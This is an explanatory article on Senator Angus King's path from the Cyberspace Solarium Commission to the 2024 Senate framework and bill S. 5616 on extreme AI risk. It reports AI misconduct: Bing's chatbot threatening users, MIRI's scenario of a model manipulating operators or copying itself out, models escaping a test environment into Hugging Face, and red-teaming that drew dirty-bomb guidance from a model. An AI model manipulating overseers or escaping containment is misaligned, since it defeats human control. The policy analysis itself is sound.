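# Senator Angus King on extreme AI risk and the 2024 Senate framework

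## Angus King's route from cybersecurity to AI policy

Angus King, born in 1944, is an independent United States senator from Maine who works mainly on defence, intelligence and cybersecurity. In April 2024 he and three colleagues, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed and Jerry Moran, proposed federal oversight of the most advanced artificial intelligence models, and that December he cosponsored a bill based on the proposal. The proposal covered only what the senators called extreme risks, meaning AI help in making biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. According to *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Sen. Angus King, 2024), it was the first congressional framework to deal only with such risks.

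King's view carries weight because, before he took up AI, he co-led a commission on cyber strategy that got a good part of its programme into law. He also sits on the committees that oversee the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, which would probably have to deal with an AI-assisted weapon if one appeared.

King trained as a lawyer, hosted a programme on Maine public television, and in 1989 founded a company that ran energy-conservation projects. He sold it in 1994, the year he won the governorship as an independent by 7,878 votes. He served as governor from 1995 to 2003. Near the end of his second term, he started a state programme to give every public middle-school student a laptop, despite considerable resistance over the cost. He entered the Senate in January 2013 and won re-election in 2018 and in November 2024, when he received 52 percent of the vote. He caucuses with the Democrats,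 and explained after his first Senate race that this was partly because a senator in neither caucus would miss most of the committee work.

As of January 2026, King sat on the Armed Services Committee and the Select Committee on Intelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Angus King's *King Secures Agreement from National Security Advisor Nominee on Cybersecurity Posture* (2026). When the framework came out in 2024, he also chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on Strategic Forces, which handles nuclear weapons. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Sen. Angus King*, a biography from his second term (2019 to 2025), also lists seats on the Energy and Natural Resources Committee and the Rules Committee. The Energy Committee is relevant to AI because the Department of Energy runs national laboratories with expertise in both computing and weapons. In September 2023, Rick Stevens of Argonne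 National Laboratory told the committee that a small group with powerful enough AI tools could one day develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. King and his cosigners quoted Stevens in the letter they sent with the framework.

### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

King came to AI policy through his work on cybersecurity. Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in section 1652 of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2019. According to *Senate Hearing 116-458*, it was to study alternative strategies for defending the country against malicious cyber activity, including deterrence, continuous engagement with attackers and reliance on international norms. The Commission launched in April 2019 with two co-chairs, King, whom Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer had appointed, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican representative from Wisconsin. It was named after Project Solarium,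 a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had teams argue for rival strategies towards the Soviet Union. The commissioners held a similar exercise, drew on more than 300 interviews and had outside teams test their strategy for weak points.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission published its report in March 2020. The report's central idea is layered cyber deterrence, which the *Executive Summary* (2020) divides into three layers. The United States shapes behaviour by working with allies on norms for conduct in cyberspace and backing them with sanctions, prosecutions and diplomacy. Government and companies deny benefits to attackers by securing important networks. The country imposes costs by keeping the means to retaliate and by disrupting hostile campaigns early, with measures short of armed conflict.

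The commissioners gave priority to denial, which means deterring attacks by making targets hard to hit, rather than to the threat of retaliation that most people associate with deterrence. Several of their recommendations followed from this priority. They wanted a national authority to certify and label the security of technology products, and a separate security certification for cloud computing. They wanted companies that assemble software and hardware to be liable when attackers exploit known flaws that the companies have left unpatched. They also asked the government to plan how it would restart the economy after a major attack.

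Much of the rest concerns who in government is in charge. "Structure is policy," King said of the report, according to ASCF's *A key commission recommends federal cyber needs to be reformed*. The commissioners proposed a Senate-confirmed National Cyber Director in the Executive Office of the President, who would be the president's main adviser on cybersecurity and coordinate policy across agencies and with private companies. Congress created the office, the Commission's most visible achievement, in the defence act for fiscal year 2021.

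The office has turned out weaker than its title suggests. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025), a review for the Commission's successor project, found that the director can examine agencies' cyber budgets but has no authority to align spending across departments. The director also has no mandate to reconcile the conflicting regulations that operators of critical infrastructure face. Congress has shown no interest in another of the Commission's structural ideas, a dedicated cybersecurity committee in each chamber.

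Ma's October 2025 figures are the latest published count of the programme's progress. About 35 percent of the original 82 recommendations (29) were fully implemented, down from 48 percent (39) a year earlier. Another 34 percent were nearing implementation. The fully implemented share had risen every year until then, from 22 percent in 2021, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, noted that this was the first of the five annual reviews to find the country going backward. Ma attributed the reversal partly to cuts in cyber diplomacy and science programmes and to the lack of stable leadership at agencies such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal government's civilian cyber defender. The successor project is assessing its own agenda, and it counts a recommendation as implemented once a law, an executive order or another definitive action has adopted it. The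 percentages therefore measure political uptake and are little guide to how secure networks are.

King is a former co-chair of the Commission, which closed in December 2021, but sources differ on his title. His office still called him co-chair in April 2024 and again that December, in *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (2024). Lawfare's undated biography, *Sen. Angus King*, also calls him co-chair. Ma listed him as former chairman in October 2025, and his office has written "former Co-Chair" since at least January 2026. After the Commission closed, its former executive director, Mark Montgomery, carried on its work as CSC 2.0, a project at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. The original commissioners lead that project, and King's part in it may explain why his office still called him co-chair in 2024.

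AI appeared early in the Commission's work, but in a minor role. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) opened its full report with a short story by Peter Singer and August Cole, in which a Senate aide looks out over Washington after a wave of attacks. Hackers have tricked water-treatment plants into releasing the wrong chemicals and have crashed delivery drones into crowds. The aide is drafting a bill, and in one clause of its preamble blames AI and automation for connecting computer networks to physical machinery. In the story, AI makes a society easier to attack, whereas the danger King took up in 2024 was that a model might help someone design the weapon. AI did not become a headline concern of the successor project either, and none of the five priorities that Ma set out for the Trump administration and Congress in 2025 is about it.

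### Frontier models, training compute and the 2023 executive order

A frontier model is one of the most advanced AI models of its time. In 2024 King's office used the term for models "still yet to be developed", so the senators meant their rules to cover systems they expected, not the chatbots already on sale.

Any such rule needs a way to tell which models it covers, and in 2023 and 2024 American officials used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous abilities. But compute is only a proxy for ability. As training methods improve, developers can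 get the same abilities from fewer operations, and a fixed threshold then misses models it was meant to cover.

The relevant threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips running continuously, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it.

President Biden put that number into federal policy with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Developers had to inform the Department of Commerce about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report it. Cloud providers had to report when a foreign customer used their machines for a training run of that size. Biden also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on evaluating AI-enabled cyber and biological harms, and the Department of Energy to build tools for judging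 whether a model's outputs could lead to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats. The order mostly required reporting and measurement, and developers who crossed the threshold did not need a licence to continue.

An executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it to. In their April 2024 letter, King and his cosigners described Biden's order and then asked Congress to consider a permanent framework. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By June 2026 he had issued his own AI order, which Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called a rehash of proposals from the 2023 order and from bipartisan bills. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026) is partisan, but the dates support Warner on the narrow point that federal policy on frontier models changed direction twice in about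 eighteen months, which a statute would have made harder.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities usually involves red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find out what it can be made to do. The practice is older than AI, and King had seen it used when outside red teams stress-tested the Solarium strategy. In their 2024 letter, the senators cited a study whose author got a language model to produce instructions for a dirty bomb. The author conceded that the first answers contained information broadly available online, but added that further questions drew out more precise estimates and recommendations. This evidence is only suggestive, since it doesn't show whether the instructions would have worked or how much they would have helped someone who already had a search engine. A dirty bomb is a radiological weapon, a category missing from the framework but added in the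 December bill.

That study is about misuse, which is harm done by people who use a model for bad purposes. Misuse was King's stated concern in 2024, when he wanted federal oversight so that AI "cannot be misused by bad actors looking to cause harm". The other kind of worry, called loss of control, is about harm that comes from an AI system's own behaviour even when its users mean well. Bernie Sanders, the Senate's only other independent, has raised that worry. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. They would also halt work on the most advanced models until a new federal department had written safety rules. Sanders feared a superintelligence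 that "could act independently of human control".

The two worries call for different laws. Checking who buys AI chips may stop a terrorist, but it does nothing about a model that misbehaves for an honest customer. Testing can address both worries if testers look for both. The two have become harder to separate since 2024. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse described growing concern in September 2026 that developers were losing control of frontier models, following several high-profile cyber incidents. An AI system that breaks into computers on its own initiative falls within King's field of cybersecurity, but his 2024 formula would not cover it because no bad actor is involved.

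### What King carried over from cyber strategy

King did not mention the Commission in his statement on the framework, but his office cited it as a credential further down the same announcement. Any link between the Commission and the framework is therefore an inference from comparing the texts, though I think a reasonable one.

The line from one to the other is therefore an inference from comparing the texts, though a fairly safe one.

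King's focus on foreign adversaries carried over most clearly from cybersecurity to AI. The commissioners based their 2020 case on threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In their 2024 letter, the senators expressed fear of hostile states using AI and demanded that American companies keep their lead over those states. Both documents also express wariness of regulation. In 2020 King and Gallagher wrote that they did not want to impose onerous rules on companies, and in 2024 King and his cosigners warned against requirements that would keep new firms out of the market.

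The idea of setting standards for critical systems probably also came from the Commission. It wanted certification for cloud services and technology products, reasoning that private owners will not secure systems the public depends on unless someone sets a baseline. The framework would apply similar reasoning to frontier models, whose developers would have to put safeguards in place under federal supervision. The senators wanted one agency or coordinating body to oversee these safeguards, much as the Commission had wanted a single National Cyber Director. The director's later difficulties are a warning that an office created by law can still lack the budget power to make other agencies follow it.

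Nearly everything in the framework belongs to the denial layer, though the senators' hope for international coordination touches on the first layer. The framework leaves out the third layer, retaliation. King has kept that for cyberattacks, and he still presses officials about the lack of a deterrent against them.

King deserves only part of the credit for this. Romney's name came first on the framework, Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee at the time, and worry about foreign adversaries is common among senators who work on defence. Biden's executive order is a closer source for the 10^26 threshold and most of the list of weapons than anything the Commission wrote.

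## The April 2024 framework for overseeing the most advanced AI models

On 16 April 2024, Romney, Reed, Moran and King wrote to the four leaders of the Senate's AI working group: Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. They enclosed a two-page outline, the "Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks". The Office of Senator Reed (2024) posted both documents.

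The framework was never law. The senators called their letter "an attempt to start a dialogue", and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described the outline that month as "not yet a piece of formal legislation". AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, gives 16 April 2024 as the date the framework was proposed and, mistakenly, as the date it was enacted.

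Each senator issued his own statement. King described the framework as guidelines for federal oversight, according to the Office of Sen. Angus King. He wanted the country to move "carefully, warily, and thoughtfully" into an AI future and to stay a step ahead of new technology. Romney described greater stakes, citing risks to "our humanity at large", but hoped only that the framework would be a starting point for discussion. Reed was the most impatient ("We can't wait to act") and the only one to mention ethical issues. Moran talked mostly about keeping a competitive edge over adversaries.

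None of the four senators mentioned licensing, and the word does not appear in their letter. It appears only in the outline, where licensing is the strongest power proposed. The Press Herald in Maine did report on a tiered licensing structure.

### From renting chips to releasing a model

The framework covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and it was either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The framework was meant to prevent biological weapons, but it would not have covered a specialised model for designing viruses if training took only 10^25 operations, however dangerous the model was.

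A hypothetical company, Alder, plans to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It rents 30,000 chips from a cloud provider for just under four months. Each chip performs 10^15 operations a second.

The provider must report the large rental to the federal oversight body and check who Alder is, taking particular care if foreign persons are involved. Banks follow similar know-your-customer rules. Alder must separately notify the oversight body before training starts, so officials could compare the two reports and spot a developer that had failed to report. The senators did not say the body could stop the training run.

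During development, Alder builds in safeguards against the four extreme risks and follows cybersecurity standards so that nobody steals or leaks the model. The senators left open whether Alder would have to report on this work, writing that developers "could be required" to do so.

Alder needs a licence only to release the finished model. The evaluation covers only whether the safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear misuse are good enough, so officials could not hold the model back over bias or copyright. If they judge the risk low, Alder may get a licence for open-source release, which lets anyone download and run the model. If the model still gives real help with, say, writing malware, the licence might allow only vetted customers or limited public use.

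The outline has no penalties, no deadline for the evaluation and no appeal. It also has no tier for a model too dangerous for any customer, though the licence requirement implies that officials could refuse a licence. Since the licence applies to release, Alder could apparently use the model internally without one.

The senators offered four candidates for the oversight body:

- A new interagency body, modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several agencies jointly review foreign investments for security risks.
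- The Department of Commerce, which has the National Institute of Standards and Technology for technical standards and the Bureau of Industry and Security for export controls.
- The Department of Energy, which knows supercomputing and has long experience with classified information.
- An entirely new agency, on the reasoning that these risks don't fit neatly into any existing one.

The senators wanted whichever oversight body Congress chose to have AI scientists on staff, along with weapons and security specialists on loan from other agencies. It would also report to Congress on new risks and regularly reconsider the compute threshold.

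### How good was the evidence on weapons?

Many of the letter's 28 footnotes cite official warnings that AI could one day help someone build a weapon. One such warning is Rick Stevens's testimony about small groups with powerful AI tools. As head of computing and life sciences at Argonne, Stevens was well placed to judge, but his forecast had no date, and the letter cites no test to support it.

On biology, the senators did cite research, writing that findings from RAND, a policy research organisation, and several other groups showed that some models could produce outputs that might assist a biological attack. They conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of this information online, but they worried about a single tool that gathers it for non-experts who type simple prompts.

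By then, RAND had published a test of that worry. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of three people play attackers planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult, one team had only the internet and two others had the internet plus one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Three extra teams with different backgrounds also used the models, bringing the total to 15 teams.

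Four biology experts and four security experts then gave every plan two scores from 1 to 9, one for biological feasibility and one for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean (the square root of their product), which suits the subject because an attack fails if either its biology or its operations fail. A plan that scores 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

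They found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. The models produced some troubling answers, but these mostly matched what was already on the internet.

The senators cited an earlier RAND report, from 2023. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, described preliminary findings that AI could generate concerning text and left its operational impact to future research. The senators' sentence describes that report fairly. But in January 2024, about three months before the letter, RAND published its final results, having looked for a practical effect and found none. Readers of the letter would not have learned this, and the footnote shows that whoever prepared it last visited the older report in December 2023.

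The null result is also weak evidence. Only four teams worked without a model, and an exercise that small could easily miss a moderate effect. Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the researchers probably mattered much more than access to AI. Most teams were also supposed to include someone with biology experience, so they were not quite the non-experts the senators had in mind. The models dated from summer 2023, and the study did not measure how far the models fell short of being useful.

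Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described a similar experiment by OpenAI, in which people worked alone and GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Critics objected to a statistical correction that changed which results counted as significant. Walsh, by contrast, cautioned against reading too much into the uplift, because the experiment measured access to information and making a weapon requires more than that.

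By the end of 2025 two other RAND authors had reached a much more worrying conclusion, that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. For *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and reported that all three gave accurate guidance. They disagree with the sceptics largely about tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people supposedly can't get from text. They think safety assessments rely too heavily on it as a barrier, and point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Still, their evidence is a set of dialogues, which helps show whether the instructions are right, but much less whether a novice could carry them out or would do worse with a search engine.

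Evidence since the senators wrote has strengthened their case but hasn't settled the matter. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which still found AI's "real-world impact" on bad actors' ability to make pandemic pathogens unclear. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers showed in 2026 that AI-assisted design could help engineer viruses that attack bacteria. This is useful for medicine and also a sign of how quickly biological design is advancing. The senators' warning about cyber risks has held up best. FAS also noted that in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that the company judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

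### MIRI's reply: loss of control and a moving threshold

The senators asked for comments by 17 May 2024 (Office of Senator Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). On that day the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, sent its reply to Romney's office. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" but argued that it left out half the problem.

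The framework left out half of the risk, loss of control. Developers understand little of what goes on inside their models, so they can't reliably predict how one will behave in a new situation. MIRI gave the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023 although nobody had designed it to. The harm was minor because the chatbot could do little. Even before anyone outside the company used it, a more capable system might launch a cyberattack to get resources, manipulate its operators or copy itself out of the developer's computers.

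MIRI's main request was therefore that evaluators also test for dangerous behaviour by the model itself, starting during training. Under the senators' outline, Alder's model faces an evaluation only before release, by which time staff may have been running it internally for months. MIRI also wanted cybersecurity standards that prevent a model from escaping as well as being stolen. It admitted that the tests it wanted evaluators to run barely existed, because researchers had no reliable way to get a model to show everything it can do.

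Fears of losing control of AI grew in 2026 after a series of cyber incidents, which makes MIRI's request for early testing look more reasonable. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and warns that similar incidents may go unreported.

MIRI also recommended that the law require outside audits of safety and security, because AI companies should not be "grading their own homework". The outline called for an evaluation but did not say who would run the tests. MIRI warned against relying on safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with a copy of the model can undo that training quickly and cheaply. Officials deciding on an open-source licence would therefore have to judge Alder's model as if it had never been trained to refuse anything, and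 a model that is acceptable behind the company's own filters could fail that test.

MIRI's last objection was to the fixed threshold. Citing research on language models, it put the time in which the compute needed for a given capability halves at about eight months. After *t* months, a developer can then match a model that once took 10^26 operations with

10^26 × (1/2)^(*t*/8) operations.

If compute needs halve every eight months, they halve three times in two years, so the same capability needs one eighth as much compute, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. By December 2026, 32 months after the framework, a fourth halving cuts this to about 6 × 10^24. A developer could then match a model that just crossed the threshold in April 2024 while staying far below the threshold. The result depends heavily on the rate. Over two years, compute needs fall to a quarter if they halve every 12 months and to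 a sixteenth if they halve every six.

The senators provided for regular review of the threshold but did not say whether it should rise or fall. MIRI expected it to fall and wanted the regulator to have the power to change it quickly. MIRI wrote that the law would ideally base thresholds on capability, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it.

A lower threshold would also cover cheaper models and smaller companies, the new entrants the senators had promised to protect. MIRI did not work through this drawback. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed regulating large AI developers themselves, whichever models they build. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, gave the White House similar advice in May 2026, arguing that a system's abilities now come from the combination of the base model,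 the software around it and the available compute. A count of training operations measures only part of that combination.

### The fight over licensing

Licensing was already contentious when the framework appeared. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a federal agency to license and audit advanced models, as Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) recounts. IBM lobbied against the idea. Its executives wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause instead, and argued that many outside programmers examining an open model would find its dangers better than one company checking its own product. But liability applies after the harm is done, which makes it a weak safeguard against a harm such as an epidemic.

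The free-market R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2024) appeared the same spring as the framework and did not mention it, but called licensing schemes and new AI bureaucracies "non-starters". R Street expected them to burden companies with paperwork, weaken competition and provoke political fights that could prevent any legislation from passing. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) also described licensing as impractical and anti-competitive, but called for binding standards and a dedicated regulator. On that view, most of the senators' outline could be kept without the licensing requirement.

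The guest commentary in AI Frontiers criticises the framework more directly, quoting the tier that would allow open-source release only for low-risk models. It argues that such rules favour closed developers. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can comply fairly easily because it can monitor users and cut them off, whereas an open developer has no control once people have downloaded the model. The commentary predicts that a few large firms would end up renting out the best AI to everyone else. It also claims that proposals of this kind would criminalise uploading and downloading open models, which is wrong at least for the 2024 outline, since that contains no offences.

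MIRI and this critic agree that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can recall it. They disagree about who should carry the burden of proof. MIRI would treat the model as unprotected until tests show otherwise, while the critic would permit release unless there is solid evidence of unacceptable risk. But the critic would accept mandatory outside evaluation before release, if necessary, with the results going to government testers. They still disagree about whether officials may then block the release.

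The senators anticipated some of this when they asked for rules that would keep American industry ahead and not "bar new entrants". They mainly tried to do this by keeping the scheme narrow. It covered only future models above a very high threshold, and evaluators could consider only four risks. This works for most start-ups, because a firm that never trains a model near 10^26 operations has nothing to file. It helps much less if a newcomer wants to compete at the frontier, and hardly at all if it wants to release its best model openly.

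A licensing law could also be struck down in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis, warns that rules requiring approval before release could face challenges under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. The two-page outline does not address these possible challenges.

In 2026 the government began restricting releases without such a law. In June the Trump administration effectively limited the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold one back temporarily, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* called a "de facto" licensing scheme. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that Congress urgently needed to pass a statute because officials had apparently been caught by surprise and had to improvise. In August a group of senators asked the administration for clear rules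 in statute, in a letter posted by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). These events weaken the objection that licensing would involve the government in release decisions, because it is already involved. Companies now face restrictions without the published criteria that the 2024 framework would have begun to provide.

### The working group's roadmap

In May 2024, Schumer's Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its own plan, which was out by the day the comment period on the four senators' framework closed. The plan's policy recommendations neither mention the framework nor call for a licence. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024), in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*, observed that the group did not contemplate a comprehensive AI law. The group's most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation.

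The roadmap refers some of the framework's concerns to Senate committees. The working group acknowledged that AI could increase the risk from bioweapons. It asked committees to work out when export controls on powerful AI systems would make sense, and to specify which circumstances "would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". King and his colleagues had given the group an answer to that second question a month earlier. The group was closer to MIRI's ideal on thresholds, favouring rules based on what a system can do, with proxy measures as a stopgap where tests fall short.

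Roll Call reported that the roadmap "largely sidestepped" the threat to humanity and mentioned existential risk only once. That is slightly harsh, because the introduction refers to "potential doomsday scenarios" and a later passage asks committees to assess the risks of artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that matches people across most tasks). But the working group left every decision on these dangers to the committees. In June, Romney told Roll Call that a law was unlikely that year "because we move as slow as molasses".

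## The December 2024 bill and what followed it

On 19 December 2024, eight months after the framework, Romney introduced S. 5616 with Reed, Moran, King and a new partner, the New Hampshire Democrat Maggie Hassan. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) puts oversight in the Department of Commerce and adds radiological weapons to the list of extreme risks. It also sets deadlines and penalties, and drops licensing.

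In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, Moran mentioned feedback from the technology industry and government but didn't say what it had changed. King reused much of his April statement and again listed only four kinds of threat, omitting the radiological one.

### Which models and machines the bill covered

The senators kept the framework's threshold of 10^26 operations and its test of what a model can do or is designed for, but added radioactive materials to the list of subjects. They also required that users in the United States be able to access the model.

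The condition about access fits badly with the rest of the bill. The bill required developers to follow federal red-teaming standards while they were still training a model, before it had any users. The senators probably meant to cover such models anyway, because their definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, but a company's lawyers could have argued that the bill left these models out.

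Commerce would recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do, but only Congress could make them. MIRI had wanted a regulator that could lower the threshold quickly.

Owners of very large data centres had to report each site's location and owner. The line was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, and a site of that size could reach the model threshold quickly:

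10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

That assumes every chip runs at full speed throughout. At 40 percent of capacity the run takes about 29 days.

A smaller site can do the same work more slowly and stay below the reporting threshold. Alder, the hypothetical company used above, rents 30,000 chips that together perform 3 × 10^19 operations a second, less than a third of that threshold. If the site held only these chips, its owner would not have to report it, even though Alder's model uses three times the compute at which the bill starts to cover a model.

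The customer checks were also narrower than in April. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have had to record a customer's name, internet address, location and ultimate owners, but only when dealing with foreign persons, so an American company like Alder would not be checked. The senators had also dropped the notice before training, which was a way to catch developers who failed to report.

### From the take-home test to a ban

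The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office under a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more. The bill would also have authorised $50 million for the office, though Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately.

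The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) described a team of 50 technical experts. The bill would have let the office hire up to 50 people outside ordinary civil-service rules, so its total staff could have been larger or smaller than 50.

The office's main tool was what Sen. King's staff called a "take-home test". Officials would design an evaluation, and Alder would run it on its own model and send in the results. Officials would grade the results against standard rubrics and could ask for more material. MIRI had warned the senators against letting companies grade their own homework. Under this arrangement officials would do the grading, but Alder would still run the evaluation unsupervised.

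The evaluation measured a model against a "baseline risk", defined as a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without access to a covered frontier model. RAND's experiment on biological attacks made the same kind of comparison. If, to use invented numbers, 2 in 100 volunteers can plan a workable attack without Alder's model and 5 in 100 can with it, the evaluation is meant to detect that difference. The senators let the under secretary decide what difference would be too large.

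This baseline excludes only covered models, so any help people can get from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations counts as already available. The baseline therefore rises as these smaller models improve. A new large model then adds less by comparison and looks safer in the test, even though the public is in more danger than before.

Once Alder had tested its model, it would notify the under secretary, who could open a review and would have 90 days to finish it. If Alder had not sufficiently reduced the listed risks, the under secretary could prohibit release but would have to explain why. Alder could demand a second review, also limited to 90 days, and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have another 90 days. The full process could take about nine months.

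The bill reserves a prison sentence of up to ten years for people who knowingly release a model after the under secretary has prohibited it. Other breaches carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. If Alder skipped the test and released its model, it would risk the fine, but nobody would go to prison, because officials would not yet have prohibited the release. Some accounts implied a broader threat of prison. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers who did not comply could face up to ten years.

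### The "presumption of approval"

King's office also announced that the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval". The Center for AI Policy and FedScoop repeated the phrase, but it does not appear in the bill. Nothing in section 5 (reviews), section 8 (developers' duties) or section 9 (penalties) directs officials to favour approval or to approve a model when in doubt.

The phrase still fairly describes how the process starts. Alder doesn't need permission to release its model. It has to test the model, give notice and submit its results, and it may go ahead if the under secretary chooses not to open a review. Once a review is open, Alder has no presumption in its favour, and the under secretary judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

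Read literally, the bill would let Alder release the model while that review was pending, even the day after filing its notice. Section 8 requires notice but no waiting period, and section 9 forbids release only after a ban. The senators probably didn't intend this, since King's office described a 90-day window for review before deployment, and Commerce could have closed the gap with regulations on timing. Without such regulations, the review would be useless for an open model, because nobody can recall one after release. A ban could still work against a model on Alder's own servers, because users would depend on the company for continued access.

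The bill also did not regulate internal use. It defined "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so Alder's staff could use an unreleased model indefinitely without triggering a review. This omission looks more serious now than it did in 2024. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of a test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). That happened during evaluation, so a power to block release would not have prevented it. The bill's red-teaming standards might have helped, but its security standards were mainly meant to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and other sensitive information.

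### What changed between April and December

| | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Four candidates | New office in Commerce |
| Extreme risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Notice before training | Required | Dropped |
| Customer checks | All large rentals, with extra care for foreign persons | Foreign persons only |
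| Safeguards during development | Required; reporting left open | Required, with reporting |
| Release | Licence, with tiers | No licence; officials may prohibit |
| Time limit for review | None given | 90 days |
| Appeal | None given | Second review, then the Secretary of Commerce |
| Penalties | None given | Fines and prison |
| Compute threshold | Oversight body reviews it regularly | Commerce recommends changes to Congress |

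The bill dropped the licence tiers, which made the scheme easier on developers in most cases but less flexible in difficult ones. Under the framework, officials could have let Alder sell a risky model only to vetted customers. The bill let them only permit or prohibit its release, although Alder could tighten its safeguards and ask for a second review.

### Did the bill address misalignment?

Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill as a safeguard against what MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, called the "misuse and misalignment" of frontier models. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend, which is one way to lose control of it.

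The bill gives this claim little support. Section 5(c)(1)(D) bars the under secretary from requiring evaluations for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, so officials could not have required a general test of whether a model deceives its operators or resists being shut down. Cyber evaluations might have covered a model that breaks into computers on its own initiative, since the definition of red-teaming includes "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" related to the listed dangers. But the baseline measures what a person can do, which suits misuse much better than loss of control. Otherwise, loss of control could have come up in the office's studies of unforeseen risks. The first study was due within three years, and its findings would have gone to Congress without binding any developer.

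MacKenzie also wrote that the office would "evaluate and test" models, but developers would have run the tests and the office would have judged the results.

The Center for AI Policy was just as enthusiastic, saying the bill would provide a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation". The arguments against it have to be drawn from broader debates about AI regulation. R Street had called new AI bureaucracies a non-starter that spring, and S. 5616 would have created one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported a broader argument from House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said in September 2026 that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. S. 5616 imposed no moratorium, so Johnson's point about China applies only to the delay from reviews and appeals. Nine months of delay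 could still be a serious commercial loss for a company whose rivals release new models every few months.

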